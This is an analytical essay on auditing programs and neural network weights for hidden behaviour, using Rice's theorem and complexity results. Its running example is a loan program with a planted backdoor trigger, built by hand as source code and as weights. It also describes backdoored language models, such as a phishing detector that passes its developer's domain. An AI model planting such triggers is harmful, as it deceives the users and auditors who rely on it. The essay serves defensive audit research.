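# Undecidability and illegibility in auditing neural network weights and programs

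## What an audit of code or weights has to establish

An auditor of a computer program tries to establish whether it has a stated behaviour, for instance whether it ever sends passwords to an outside address or makes a hidden exception to a rule that should bind every customer. Organisations now want the same assurance about neural networks, especially the large language models they download and run on their own machines. The auditor of a network receives a file of weights, the numbers the network learned in training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the number of weights in the billions.

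People give two reasons why a file of neural network weights can't be audited the way source code is. The undecidability claim is that, by Rice's theorem (1953), no single procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, so none can certify a neural network. The illegibility claim is that weights lack the names, modules and readable change history that let people review code, so someone who has the whole file still can't connect it to what the network does.

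Undecidability and illegibility call for different responses, because a better method may make an illegible file legible but cannot make an undecidable question decidable. Yet people who argue about AI models often make both claims together.

### What the auditor holds

Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor executes. The translation usually discards comments and most names but keeps the logic, and reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its binary. A binary can also differ from what its source describes. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a post by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, retells Ken Thompson's 1984 example of a compiler that secretly inserts malicious code into whatever it compiles. A reviewer could then read clean source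 and still run a compromised program.

A weights file consists of arrays of numbers. Running the model also requires its architecture, which specifies how to combine the numbers, and software that carries out the computation. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and it takes a fixed number of arithmetic steps. A commenter on Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) objected to calling such models open source, arguing that weights are a model's machine code. The comparison is fair in at least one respect, since the recipient of a binary or a weights file may never see what went into compiling or training it.

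An auditor's access depends on what the publisher releases. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes closed models, which outsiders can reach only through an interface, from open-weight models, whose weights users can obtain, and from open-source models, whose training process is also public. The auditor of a closed model has black-box access and can only run the system and observe its behavior. An auditor with white-box access also has the code or weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) uses a stricter definition of white-box access, which requires the full weights and architecture plus all the inputs, system prompts and configuration data that the model needs to run.

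Someone with white-box access to a file may not understand it or know where it came from. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), advise organisations to check a cryptographic signature before they test anything, because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A signature shows that the file is the one its publisher released, but not whether the publisher was honest about what it contains.

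### A loan program with a hidden exception

Suppose a lender's program takes six yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant's income is high enough, whether the applicant's debts are low enough, and the four binary digits of a code that staff type into a form. The lender's stated rule is to approve when income and debt both pass. The program does that, and it also approves anyone whose code is 1011. As source code with helpful names (the prefix 0b marks a binary number in the Python language), it looks like this:

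```
def approve_loan(income_ok, debt_ok, code):
    meets_rule = income_ok and debt_ok
    has_override = (code == 0b1011)
    return meets_rule or has_override
```

Six binary inputs make 64 possible applications. The honest rule approves the 16 that pass both tests, one for each possible code. This program approves 19 because it also accepts every application with the code 1011. There are four of these, and the honest rule already approves one, so an audit must find the other three.

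Security researchers call such an exception a backdoor, meaning a deliberately planted behaviour that appears only on inputs its author chose. The input pattern that sets it off, here the code, is the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* defines this formally with a function V that equals 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The model behaves normally where V is 0 and produces the attacker's chosen output where V is 1. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a real case similar to the loan example, in which a model used as a phishing detector confidently passes any email from its developer's own domain, however malicious. The model was trained on fewer than 100 examples for half an hour on one graphics processor.

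Now strip the names from the source:

```
def f(a, b, c):
    d = a and b
    e = (c == 11)
    return d or e
```

The number 11 is 1011 in binary, and the program behaves exactly as before. The reviewer has lost the words "income", "debt" and "override", which explained what each part was for and made the exception look suspicious. A patient reader can still recover the logic from four lines.

The third form is a neural network that a person could write by hand. Let income and debt be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let c1 to c4 be the digits of the code.

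```
h1 = max(0, income + debt - 1)
h2 = max(0, c1 - c2 + c3 + c4 - 2)
approve if h1 + h2 > 0
```

The first intermediate value, h1, equals 1 when both tests pass and 0 otherwise. For the second, the code 1011 gives 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Each wrong digit lowers the sum by one, and the max operation replaces anything negative with zero, so the other fifteen codes all give 0. The network approves the same 19 applications. Stored as a weights file, it comes to sixteen numbers:

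```
1  1  0  0  0  0  -1
0  0  1 -1  1  1  -2
1  1
```

The first two rows hold the multipliers for income, debt and the four digits, followed by the constant that the network adds. The last row holds the multipliers for h1 and h2. Anyone who knows the order of the columns can read the trigger from the second row, which has a 1 for each 1 in the code and a −1 for the 0. The code is, if anything, easier to see here than in the renamed source, where it appears as the number 11. So being numbers does not by itself make weights unreadable, and *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that language models can compile programs into weights and read input layers. Trained weights are usually harder to read, because training seldom gives a rule its own row.

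The three forms also show the difference between semantic and syntactic properties, which Rice's theorem depends on. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, calls a property of a network semantic if it depends only on which output goes with which input, not on how the parameters encode that function. All three forms have the semantic property "approves somebody who fails the debt test". Only the first has the syntactic property "contains the characters 1011", so a scanner that searched for that string would miss the backdoor in the other two.

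In the weights file too, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Doubling every number in the second row changes five entries (the other two are zeros), yet the network still approves the same 19 applications. Changing only the −2 to −3 keeps h2 from ever rising above zero, which removes the backdoor and leaves the 16 legitimate approvals. Changing it to −1 instead lets five codes open the exception, which raises the approvals to 31.

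With black-box access, an auditor of this program can try all 64 inputs. Someone who tests at random has a 3 in 64 chance per attempt of hitting an improper approval, and someone who already suspects the code 1011 needs only one run, with a failing income. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly observes that testing for known behaviours is relatively straightforward. Testing is harder when the trigger is unknown and long, because every further digit in the code doubles the number of inputs to try. Each digit adds only one number to the row of weights that reveals the trigger, so reading the weights would be more efficient than running the program, provided the row stayed this clean.

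One improper approval proves that the exception exists, but the auditor has to cover every input, by trial or by argument, to establish that there is none. Agarwal distinguishes two requirements for a procedure that does this. Soundness means never certifying a bad system, and completeness means never rejecting a good one. Soundness alone is not enough, since a procedure could achieve it by rejecting every system.

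### How the two claims run together

Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that must be right about every program, whereas a team doing interpretability (research into how networks compute what they compute) studies one model and may use whatever is peculiar to it. *Humility about the unknowable*, an essay replying to optimism about interpretability from Anthropic's chief executive, is perhaps the clearest case of overlooking this difference. It concludes from the theorem that no amount of feature extraction or circuit-tracing could guarantee a complete account of the future behaviour of a model capable of universal computation, meaning one that can carry out any program. Whether deployed models have this ability in the required sense is a separate question. Even if they do, the theorem doesn't rule out verifying a particular model, just as it doesn't prevent the loan program from being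 easy to verify, although that program is written in a universal language.

The essay states that the theorem also covers ordinary programs. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) states for these programs that no static analysis tool, meaning one that examines a program without running it, can determine in general whether the program will violate a policy. Undecidability therefore cannot explain why weights are worse than code, because it applies to both.

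Other writers present the claims together without deriving one from the other. *The verification gap* presents Rice's theorem, then flaws in hardware, training methods and audits, as parts of one warning, though the flaws would call for engineering, which cannot overcome the theorem. A contributor to Scientific American cites a proof that we can never know which goals a language model has learned until it misbehaves, and uses it to dismiss Anthropic's claim to have isolated millions of concepts inside a model. But a proof that nobody can certify all of a model's future conduct does not refute a claim to have found some of its concepts.

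Some questions are intractable rather than undecidable, meaning that a procedure for answering them exists but no known one stays practical as the input grows. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists undecidability results for general programs alongside hardness results for neural networks, which show only intractability, under the single heading of computational limits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) deliberately uses "unverifiability" for both undecidability and intractability. It explains the distinction, but a reader who sees only the word "unverifiability" could easily miss it.

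Other accounts exaggerate in the opposite direction, by overstating how well ordinary software can be understood. Semgrep wrote that reverse engineers can take a typical program in binary form and arrive at "a total description of its behavior", and that nothing close to this exists for models. Digital Trends repeated the contrast for a general audience, describing software that analysts can reverse engineer "to fully map out its behavior". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had contrasted language models with Microsoft Word, which "does precisely what it's engineered to do." But Word receives regular security patches to fix behavior its engineers did not intend. Semgrep's claim is more defensible, since it is about a typical program and Rice's theorem does not stop a skilled analyst from understanding a particular one. It is still too generous as a standard of comparison. No general method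 can produce a total description of a program's behavior, and assuming that one is available for binaries makes weights look different in kind before anyone has examined them.

The industry also defends open weights by pointing to open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with many corporate signatories, describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run", and cites open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) is much less hopeful, concluding that openness of data and weights "does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* counters such pessimism by arguing that comparing weights, reconstructing triggers and probing a network's internal activity all require access of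 some kind. That seems right, but how well these methods work once an auditor has access is a separate, empirical question.

### The auditor's questions

An auditor first has to define what is being examined. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) explains that Rice's theorem can't be applied to deception detectors until someone specifies the property meant by "deception" and the class of computations. The auditor also has to define the boundary of the system. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model on an isolated machine has no means of its own to send data out, even if its weights encode the intention, while the same model with email and file access may do real damage. A hidden rule may also be in the agent's stored memory or tools, where inspecting the weights would not reveal it.

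For the loan program, the object is the function from six inputs to a decision, and the property is that it approves nobody who fails either test. For anything larger, the auditor has to answer each of these questions for programs as well as weights. Weights are harder to audit in kind only if the answers reveal an obstacle that programs don't face at all. If weights just present more of the same obstacle, they are harder in degree.

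1. Does Rice's theorem apply to this object and this property?
2. If an exact answer exists in principle, what would it cost to compute?
3. What can a person, or a language model, learn by reading the source, the binary or the weights?
4. What does a comparison with an earlier version, or with the materials that went into the object, add?
5. How much of all this survives if the author has tried to defeat the audit?

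## Deciding whether Rice's theorem applies to the thing being audited

Henry Gordon Rice proved his theorem in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953). The theorem concerns sets of whole numbers that a program can list. Rice showed that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide, for every such program, whether the set it lists has the property. Textbooks now usually state the result for the functions that programs compute, which is the form an auditor needs.

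Each program m in a given language computes a function φₘ. Two programs compute the same function if they halt on the same inputs and return the same outputs there, so running forever counts as part of a program's behaviour. A property is a set S of programs. It is semantic if φₘ = φₙ implies that m and n are both in S or both outside it, and non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable if the language is Turing-complete, meaning it can express anything a computer with unlimited memory could compute.

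The property "approves somebody who fails a test" is semantic, and it is non-trivial because the backdoored loan program has it and the honest one doesn't.

### From the halting problem to the hidden exception

The proof of Rice's theorem uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually halts on x. Suppose such a procedure existed. Then somebody could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program halts on its own text. D loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

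Now suppose a vendor sells an auditing tool, `has_exception`, that reads any loan program and always reports correctly whether it approves somebody who fails a test. Take any program P and any input x, and paste them into this text:

```
def t(income_ok, debt_ok, code):
    if income_ok and debt_ok:
        return True
    if code == 0b1011:
        run(P, x)
        return True
    return False
```

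The program t approves the 16 legitimate applications whatever P does. If P halts on x, t gets past the line that runs P and also approves the three improper applications with the code 1011. If P never halts on x, t hangs on those three and makes no improper approvals. So `has_exception(t)` returns "yes" exactly when P halts on x. Pasting the text together to make t always finishes, and the vendor promised that the tool always finishes, so the two steps would solve the halting problem without anyone running t. No program can solve the halting problem, so no such tool exists.

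The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property. If a program that never answers lacks the property, we can choose a program b that has it and build a new program that first runs P on x and then behaves like b. The new program has the property exactly when P halts on x. If a program that never answers has the property, we choose a b that lacks it, and a "no" from the tool then means that P halts on x.

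An auditor often cares more about what a program does while it runs than about what it returns, because a program can send out passwords and never return anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* therefore restates Rice's theorem for sequences of actions. The proof still works because the constructed program takes no action while it waits for P to finish.

A program's behaviour can be undecidable even if it has few possible inputs. The program t has only 64, but a tester who enters 1011 for an applicant with too much debt sees nothing happen, and can't tell whether the program will eventually approve the applicant or never will.

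A guarantee that every program halts doesn't make auditing decidable either. Rice extended his result to programs that halt on every input, and then to the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a programmer can write using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. For any program P and input x, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs P on x for n steps, and misbehaves only if P has finished by then. This program always halts, but it misbehaves for some n exactly when P halts on x, so a general method for deciding whether such programs ever misbehave would also solve the halting problem.

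Both constructions need unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory can be in only finitely many states. If it runs without further input, it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat forever, so a procedure that is given the memory size can determine whether the program halts by checking for a repeated state. Whether the theorem applies to a network therefore depends largely on how much memory the network has.

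### What remains possible for programs

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that handles every program, always halts and is always right. An auditor who drops any of these requirements has methods to choose from.

Most audits concern one program, and Rice himself noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions." The LessWrong post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* overlooks this. It discusses thought experiments in which one AI agent reads another's source code to predict its actions, including Roko's Basilisk, which involves blackmail by a future AI. The post correctly states that no agent can do this reliably for arbitrary code. It then suggests that blackmail would fail because an agent couldn't determine which decision theory another agent uses, even if the other were its clone. But the agent has only one program to understand.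 Using a particular decision theory also may not be a semantic property, since two agents might make identical choices by different reasoning.

The replies to the post illustrate the first of these points with a program containing only "return 0", which obviously halts. One reply also mentions languages such as Coq, whose checker accepts only programs that halt. This guarantees little besides halting. Coq can express every primitive recursive function, so by Rice's extension no procedure can decide for all Coq programs whether they ever misbehave. However, an author can attach a proof that a particular program never misbehaves, and the checker can verify that proof.

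Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that the limits of computing make total containment of a superintelligent machine impossible in principle. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, that engineers study particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Fox (2024) also disagreed with Alfonseca and colleagues, finding in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable.

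I think CSER has the better of this argument, though it is perhaps too relaxed about particular programs.

 

CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But a program whose outcome nobody can predict today is easy to write. Suppose P in the loan program is replaced with a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The auditor then has to settle Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, to learn whether the lender makes exceptions. Honest lenders don't write programs like this, so CSER's point holds for ordinary code, but it holds less well for code written to defeat the audit.

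An auditor who needs to cover many programs can instead accept a tool that may raise false alarms but never misses a violation. Static analysers of this kind approximate the program's behaviour. One simple method tracks the range each value must lie in. When debt is set to 0 and the other inputs can be anywhere between 0 and 1, this method finds that h1 in the hand-written loan network is always 0 and h2 can reach 1, so it reports a possible improper approval. After the edit that changes −2 to −3, it finds that h2 can't exceed 0, so it certifies, without running the network, that no application that fails the debt test will be improperly approved.

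A tool that never certifies a harmful network can still raise false alarms. Suppose a harmless network computes max(0, c1) twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only that each copy lies between 0 and 1 calculates that the difference could be as high as 1, so it doesn't certify the network. A better tool would detect that the copies are equal, but it would still fail on some subtler program. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that when a policy is undecidable and every string is a possible output, any checker that never passes a forbidden output must block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate in practice, because the wrongly blocked outputs may be programs that people rarely write.

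The remaining option is to run the program on more and more inputs, for more and more steps, and stop at the first violation. This search will eventually find a violation if there is one, but it will run forever if the program is safe. Although an algorithm can list all the harmful programs, none can list all the safe ones, so no search can confirm safety in the same way.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem, which Rice stated as a conjecture in the 1953 paper, explains the asymmetry. If a procedure eventually answers "yes" for exactly the programs with some semantic property, then each of those programs has a finite set of inputs and outputs such that any other program that agrees with it on that set also has the property. One improper approval is therefore enough to show that a program misbehaves, but no finite list of proper decisions can show that it never will, because another program could make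 the same decisions and then misbehave on the next input.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to some useful checks. A scanner can decide whether a program contains a particular instruction, because that is a syntactic property. Running a program for a million steps on a given input shows whether it sends a message within those steps. The theorem also limits only what an auditor can predict from a program's text, so a bank that can't establish whether its loan program makes exceptions can still put a monitor in front of the payment system. If the monitor sees every approval and can stop each one, it can block exactly those where the applicant's income or debt fails the bank's test.

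### Networks with fixed memory

Unlike a program in a Turing-complete language, which may run forever, a forward pass through a network always halts because its number of steps is fixed. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many inputs. One procedure therefore works for all such networks, whatever their size: read the architecture, run every possible input, and check the complete table of results. For the loan network, this takes 64 runs. A language model that reads up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length inputs. That is far too many to run, but the question is still decidable because the number is finite.

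An auditor can read some answers directly from the table, such as whether the network ever approves an applicant with too much debt. But if the model writes programs, an auditor may want to know whether it ever writes one that leaks passwords. Running the model on every prompt would produce a finite list of programs, and the auditor would still have to judge each one, which is the problem of auditing ordinary code again. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* shows that a correct checker exists for every limit on output length, but that no single algorithm can construct these checkers from the limit when the policy is undecidable.

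A language model generates text one token at a time, running a forward pass for each. Its context window, the text it can process at once, has a fixed length. If the model picks tokens by a fixed rule and uses only the text in the window, the window's contents determine everything it will do next, so it is a finite-state machine. It either stops or returns to an earlier window and repeats itself, and a procedure can detect which.

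Long conversations don't fit in a model's context window, so the software around the model has to decide what to keep, and that choice affects what the system can compute. In one common arrangement, the model summarises the text when the window fills up and continues from the summary. Cui, Wei and He (2026) prove in *Position* that such a system needs only a constant amount of memory however long the input is, so it can't even check whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal. Because the system has finitely many states, an auditor can work through them all, which makes its behaviour decidable even when the input length is unlimited.

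Another arrangement treats the text as a queue. The model reads the front of the queue, and the software adds the new token at the back and removes the one at the front. The queue is as long as the input. Cui and colleagues show that this system is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input, even if the model's window holds only two tokens.

This second result complicates the usual approach of asking whether language models are Turing-complete. The queue system isn't, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly. Its memory is bounded on any one input, so an auditor can decide what it will do on that input. But computability textbooks prove that no procedure can decide, for every machine of this kind, whether it accepts at least one input. A system can therefore fall short of Turing-completeness and still have undecidable behaviour.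 Its behaviour is decidable if its memory is fixed for all inputs, which in practice a cap on input length ensures.

### Networks with unlimited precision, context or memory

Many papers nevertheless claim that neural networks are Turing-complete. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes part of this history. In 1992, Siegelmann and Sontag proved the result for recurrent networks, which feed their internal values back in at each step. Bhattamishra and colleagues later extended it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by showing that a transformer can simulate a recurrent network.

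The recurrent result depends on numbers with unlimited digits, which can store unlimited data. A network can store the string 1011 as the number 0.1011. To add a 1 at the front, it divides by ten and adds 0.1, which gives 0.11011. To remove the first digit, it multiplies by ten and subtracts that digit. Two such numbers can represent a Turing machine's tape. On real hardware, where a network might use 16 bits for each number, the digits soon run out and the construction fails.

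Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks. It makes every non-trivial semantic property of what they call "RNN machines" undecidable, including robustness to small changes in the input. The proof is sound, but their definition of an RNN machine limits its relevance to trained networks. An RNN machine has infinitely many registers, each able to hold any whole number, and instructions that can jump to other instructions depending on what the registers contain. These features make it Turing-complete even without neural operations such as multiplying a vector by a matrix. Dantsin and Wolpert's own proof of Turing-completeness runs an ordinary register program and uses none of the neural operations, so the undecidability comes from the registers and jump instructions. They also note that their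 result doesn't rule out methods for restricted classes of networks, and a network with fixed precision that reads inputs of limited length belongs to such a class.

For transformers, the extra memory usually comes from a growing context window. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size and precision can compute any computable function if the prompt describes the right machine and the window grows with the memory needed. Cui and colleagues object that a model with a longer window is a different model. They argue that most proofs in this literature concern a family of transformers that grows with the input, whereas a company deploys a single transformer. They compare this to circuits. Any decidable problem has a circuit for inputs of length 10 and a larger one for length 11, but nobody concludes that a single circuit can compute everything.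 Their reading suits an audit better because the auditor receives a particular model with a particular window.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without limiting the window. The researchers prove that a single transformer with finite precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. Transformers typically mark each token's position with sines and cosines, which eventually repeat at limited precision. The weights the model gives to individual tokens can also become so small that they round to zero.

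Rice's theorem can apply when the model uses memory outside itself. Qiao and colleagues describe an agent that combines finite-precision transformers with a memory and simple tools, and prove that for every Turing machine some agent of this design does the same computation. If the memory has no limit, Rice's theorem applies to these agents as it does to programs. Cui and colleagues point out that if the surrounding software can run Python, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. An auditor of such an agent faces undecidability because the agent can run programs, and would still face it if a person had written the part that chooses which programs to run.

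### What "No Certificate for Alignment" establishes

The main theorem of Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* has two parts. For feedforward networks, which pass values from input to output without loops, exact verification is decidable but NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient general method. For Turing-complete architectures, it is undecidable by Rice's theorem. A remark after the proof places deployed language models outside the undecidable case because they have fixed windows and finite precision, so the paper does not show that auditing today's models is undecidable.

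The paper's second argument concerns evidence. Agarwal considers a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tests no input there can't tell the aligned one from the misaligned one. A verifier that runs n tests and never certifies a misaligned classifier must reject aligned ones across a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide when the boundary between aligned and misaligned is in the worst place. For nine tests, that width is 0.05.

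The proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by testing inputs, although the paper's own definition gives the verifier the system itself. The argument therefore describes black-box testing well, but it fails for an auditor who holds the weights, because that auditor can read θ, the classifier's only weight.

The argument also assumes that for any finite set of inputs, two systems can agree on the whole set and still differ in alignment. This assumption fails for models with a finite number of possible inputs, because the set could include all of them, and two systems that agree on every input have the same semantic properties. So neither Rice's theorem nor this second result, in its strict form, applies to deployed models with fixed context windows. The practical difficulty remains, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the inputs.

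Agarwal's experiment shows what access to the weights can add. It uses a small network with two inputs and 32 intermediate values, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal applied a range-tracking method like the one described above to ten nested boxes within that region. The method certified that bound for boxes covering up to 49% of the region, each of which contains far more points than anyone could test individually, but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. For the whole region, it guaranteed only that the output was at least 0.0002.

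Agarwal presents the inconclusive results as the incompleteness that the theory predicts, but they may have another explanation. The network reached 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so it might break the rule somewhere in the larger boxes, in which case the method was right to withhold a certificate. If the rule does hold there, the ranges would be too loose, and a more precise method could tighten them.

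### Finite computers and the claim about code

Real computers are finite too, as someone who wants to keep undecidability as a special problem for networks might reply. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so it has finitely many states, and a program that runs on it without outside input must halt or repeat itself. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem applies neither to that program on that laptop nor to a forward pass.

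The reply is correct, and it also removes the supposed contrast between weights and code. If the auditor takes the limits of real hardware into account, behaviour is decidable for both programs and networks. If the auditor assumes unlimited memory, Rice's theorem applies to programs, and also to networks whose precision, context or external memory can grow without limit. Network behaviour comes out undecidable and program behaviour decidable only when someone compares an idealised network with a program on a real computer.

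One reason to idealise programs more readily than networks is that the text of a program usually sets no limit on memory. The same code can run on a larger machine and do things it had no room to do before, so a programmer who proves something about it generally wants the proof to hold on any machine. A network's architecture fixes the size and precision of a forward pass and the length of its input, so a larger computer may run it faster but will compute the same function.

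An auditor of weights knows from the start that each forward pass will finish and how many steps it will take, while an auditor of code may have to prove both. If Rice's theorem makes either weights or code harder to audit, it is code, meaning source code in a general-purpose language and the binary compiled from it. A model loses this advantage once it runs in a loop with tools and a memory that can grow, and it is then in the same position as a program. Questions about the forward pass alone always have an exact answer, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find it.

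## Estimating what an exact answer would cost

A decidable question can still take too long to answer. If the lender lengthened the staff code in the loan program from 4 binary digits to 64, the program would have 66 yes-or-no inputs, including income and debt, and 2⁶⁶, or about 74 quintillion, possible applications. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about 2,300 years. Trying all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs to the language model in the previous section would take far longer.

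These numbers overstate the difficulty, because an auditor who has the weights doesn't have to try every input. In the hand-written loan network, the signs in one row of weights give the trigger, so the auditor can read off a 64-digit code too and confirm it by running the network once. The computation needed for an exact answer depends on whether the network's structure allows a shortcut like this, and for some networks nobody knows of one.

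### Turning a logic puzzle into a loan network

The standard evidence comes from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the yes-or-no variables in a formula can be set so that every clause is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". 3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. It is also NP-complete, so a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

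Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying networks built from max(0, x) operations, known as ReLU networks, is NP-complete too. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found errors in the proof and repaired them, expanding on their earlier *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Their example formula has four variables, so it fits the four-digit loan code:

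```
(c1 or c2 or c3) and (not c1 or c2 or not c3) and (not c2 or c3 or c4)
```

Suppose the lender's exception opens for every code that satisfies this formula. A small adaptation of their construction gives the network:

```
h1 = max(0, income + debt - 1)
u1 = max(0, 1 - c1 - c2 - c3)
u2 = max(0, c1 - c2 + c3 - 1)
u3 = max(0, c2 - c3 - c4)
h2 = max(0, 1 - u1 - u2 - u3)
approve if h1 + h2 > 0
```

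The value u1 is 1 when the first three digits are all 0, which is the only way to fail the first clause, and is 0 otherwise. The values u2 and u3 do the same for the other clauses, so h2 equals 1 exactly when no clause fails. Ten of the 16 codes satisfy the formula, and the network approves 46 of the 64 applications.

The same recipe turns any 3-SAT formula into a network with one input for each variable and one intermediate value for each clause. The formula has a solution exactly when the network approves somebody who fails a test. A fast exact method for auditing such networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, so the auditing problem is what computer scientists call NP-hard.

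The errors in the original proof concern inputs other than 0 and 1. Many networks accept any number in between, and entering 0.5 for every digit makes every u value 0, so the exception opens whether or not the formula has a solution. *Reluplex* added a component to reject such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange showed that the component accepts every number between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

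Their repair also shows that the computing time comes from the max operations, each of which acts as a switch that either outputs zero or passes its input through. Fixing every switch makes the rest of the network linear, so a standard method can search it in polynomial time. A network with k switches has at most 2ᵏ combinations to search, so networks with a limited number of switches are quick to verify however many weights they have.

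Other restrictions help much less. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and for networks whose weights take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to narrow networks by encoding a formula's variables as the base-4 digits of a single input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. That construction needs more precision as the formula grows, since a 16-bit number holds only eight base-4 digits.

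Ordinary code runs into the same problem without any construction at all:

```
def approve_loan(income_ok, debt_ok, c1, c2, c3, c4):
    meets_rule = income_ok and debt_ok
    exception = ((c1 or c2 or c3) and (not c1 or c2 or not c3)
                 and (not c2 or c3 or c4))
    return meets_rule or exception
```

This function has no loops and always halts, yet determining whether it ever makes an improper approval requires solving the formula. NP-hardness therefore gives no more reason than undecidability does to think that weights are harder to audit than code.

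### Transformers and the length of the input

For transformers, the computation needed for an exact answer depends on how long the input can be. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. With a limit on length, the question is decidable, but its formal difficulty depends on how the limit is written. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 tally marks or ten binary digits. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is in tally marks, but NEXPTIME-complete if it is in binary, because a short description can then permit very long texts. A NEXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time method.

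With fixed-precision arithmetic and no limit on length, the question is decidable but still NEXPTIME-hard. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analyse a simplified transformer in which each position attends to at most one other. They prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts. Both problems are therefore among the hardest that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory. They are this hard because a small transformer can count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with its size, and accept only texts long enough to complete the count.

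A backdoor with a trigger that long would be harmless in practice, because the trigger wouldn't fit in a context window. Deployed language models also have far more weights than positions in their context windows, so the version with tally marks describes them better. In that version, exactly auditing a forward pass is NP-complete, like auditing a small ReLU network or a loop-free program. But practical methods are less developed for transformers. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) finds only a few works on verifying them.

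### A bounded form of Rice's theorem

The 3-SAT argument concerns one kind of question, while Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial semantic property. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan looked for an equally general result for Boolean circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Circuits are relevant to auditing because engineers can translate both loop-free programs and fixed-precision forward passes into them.

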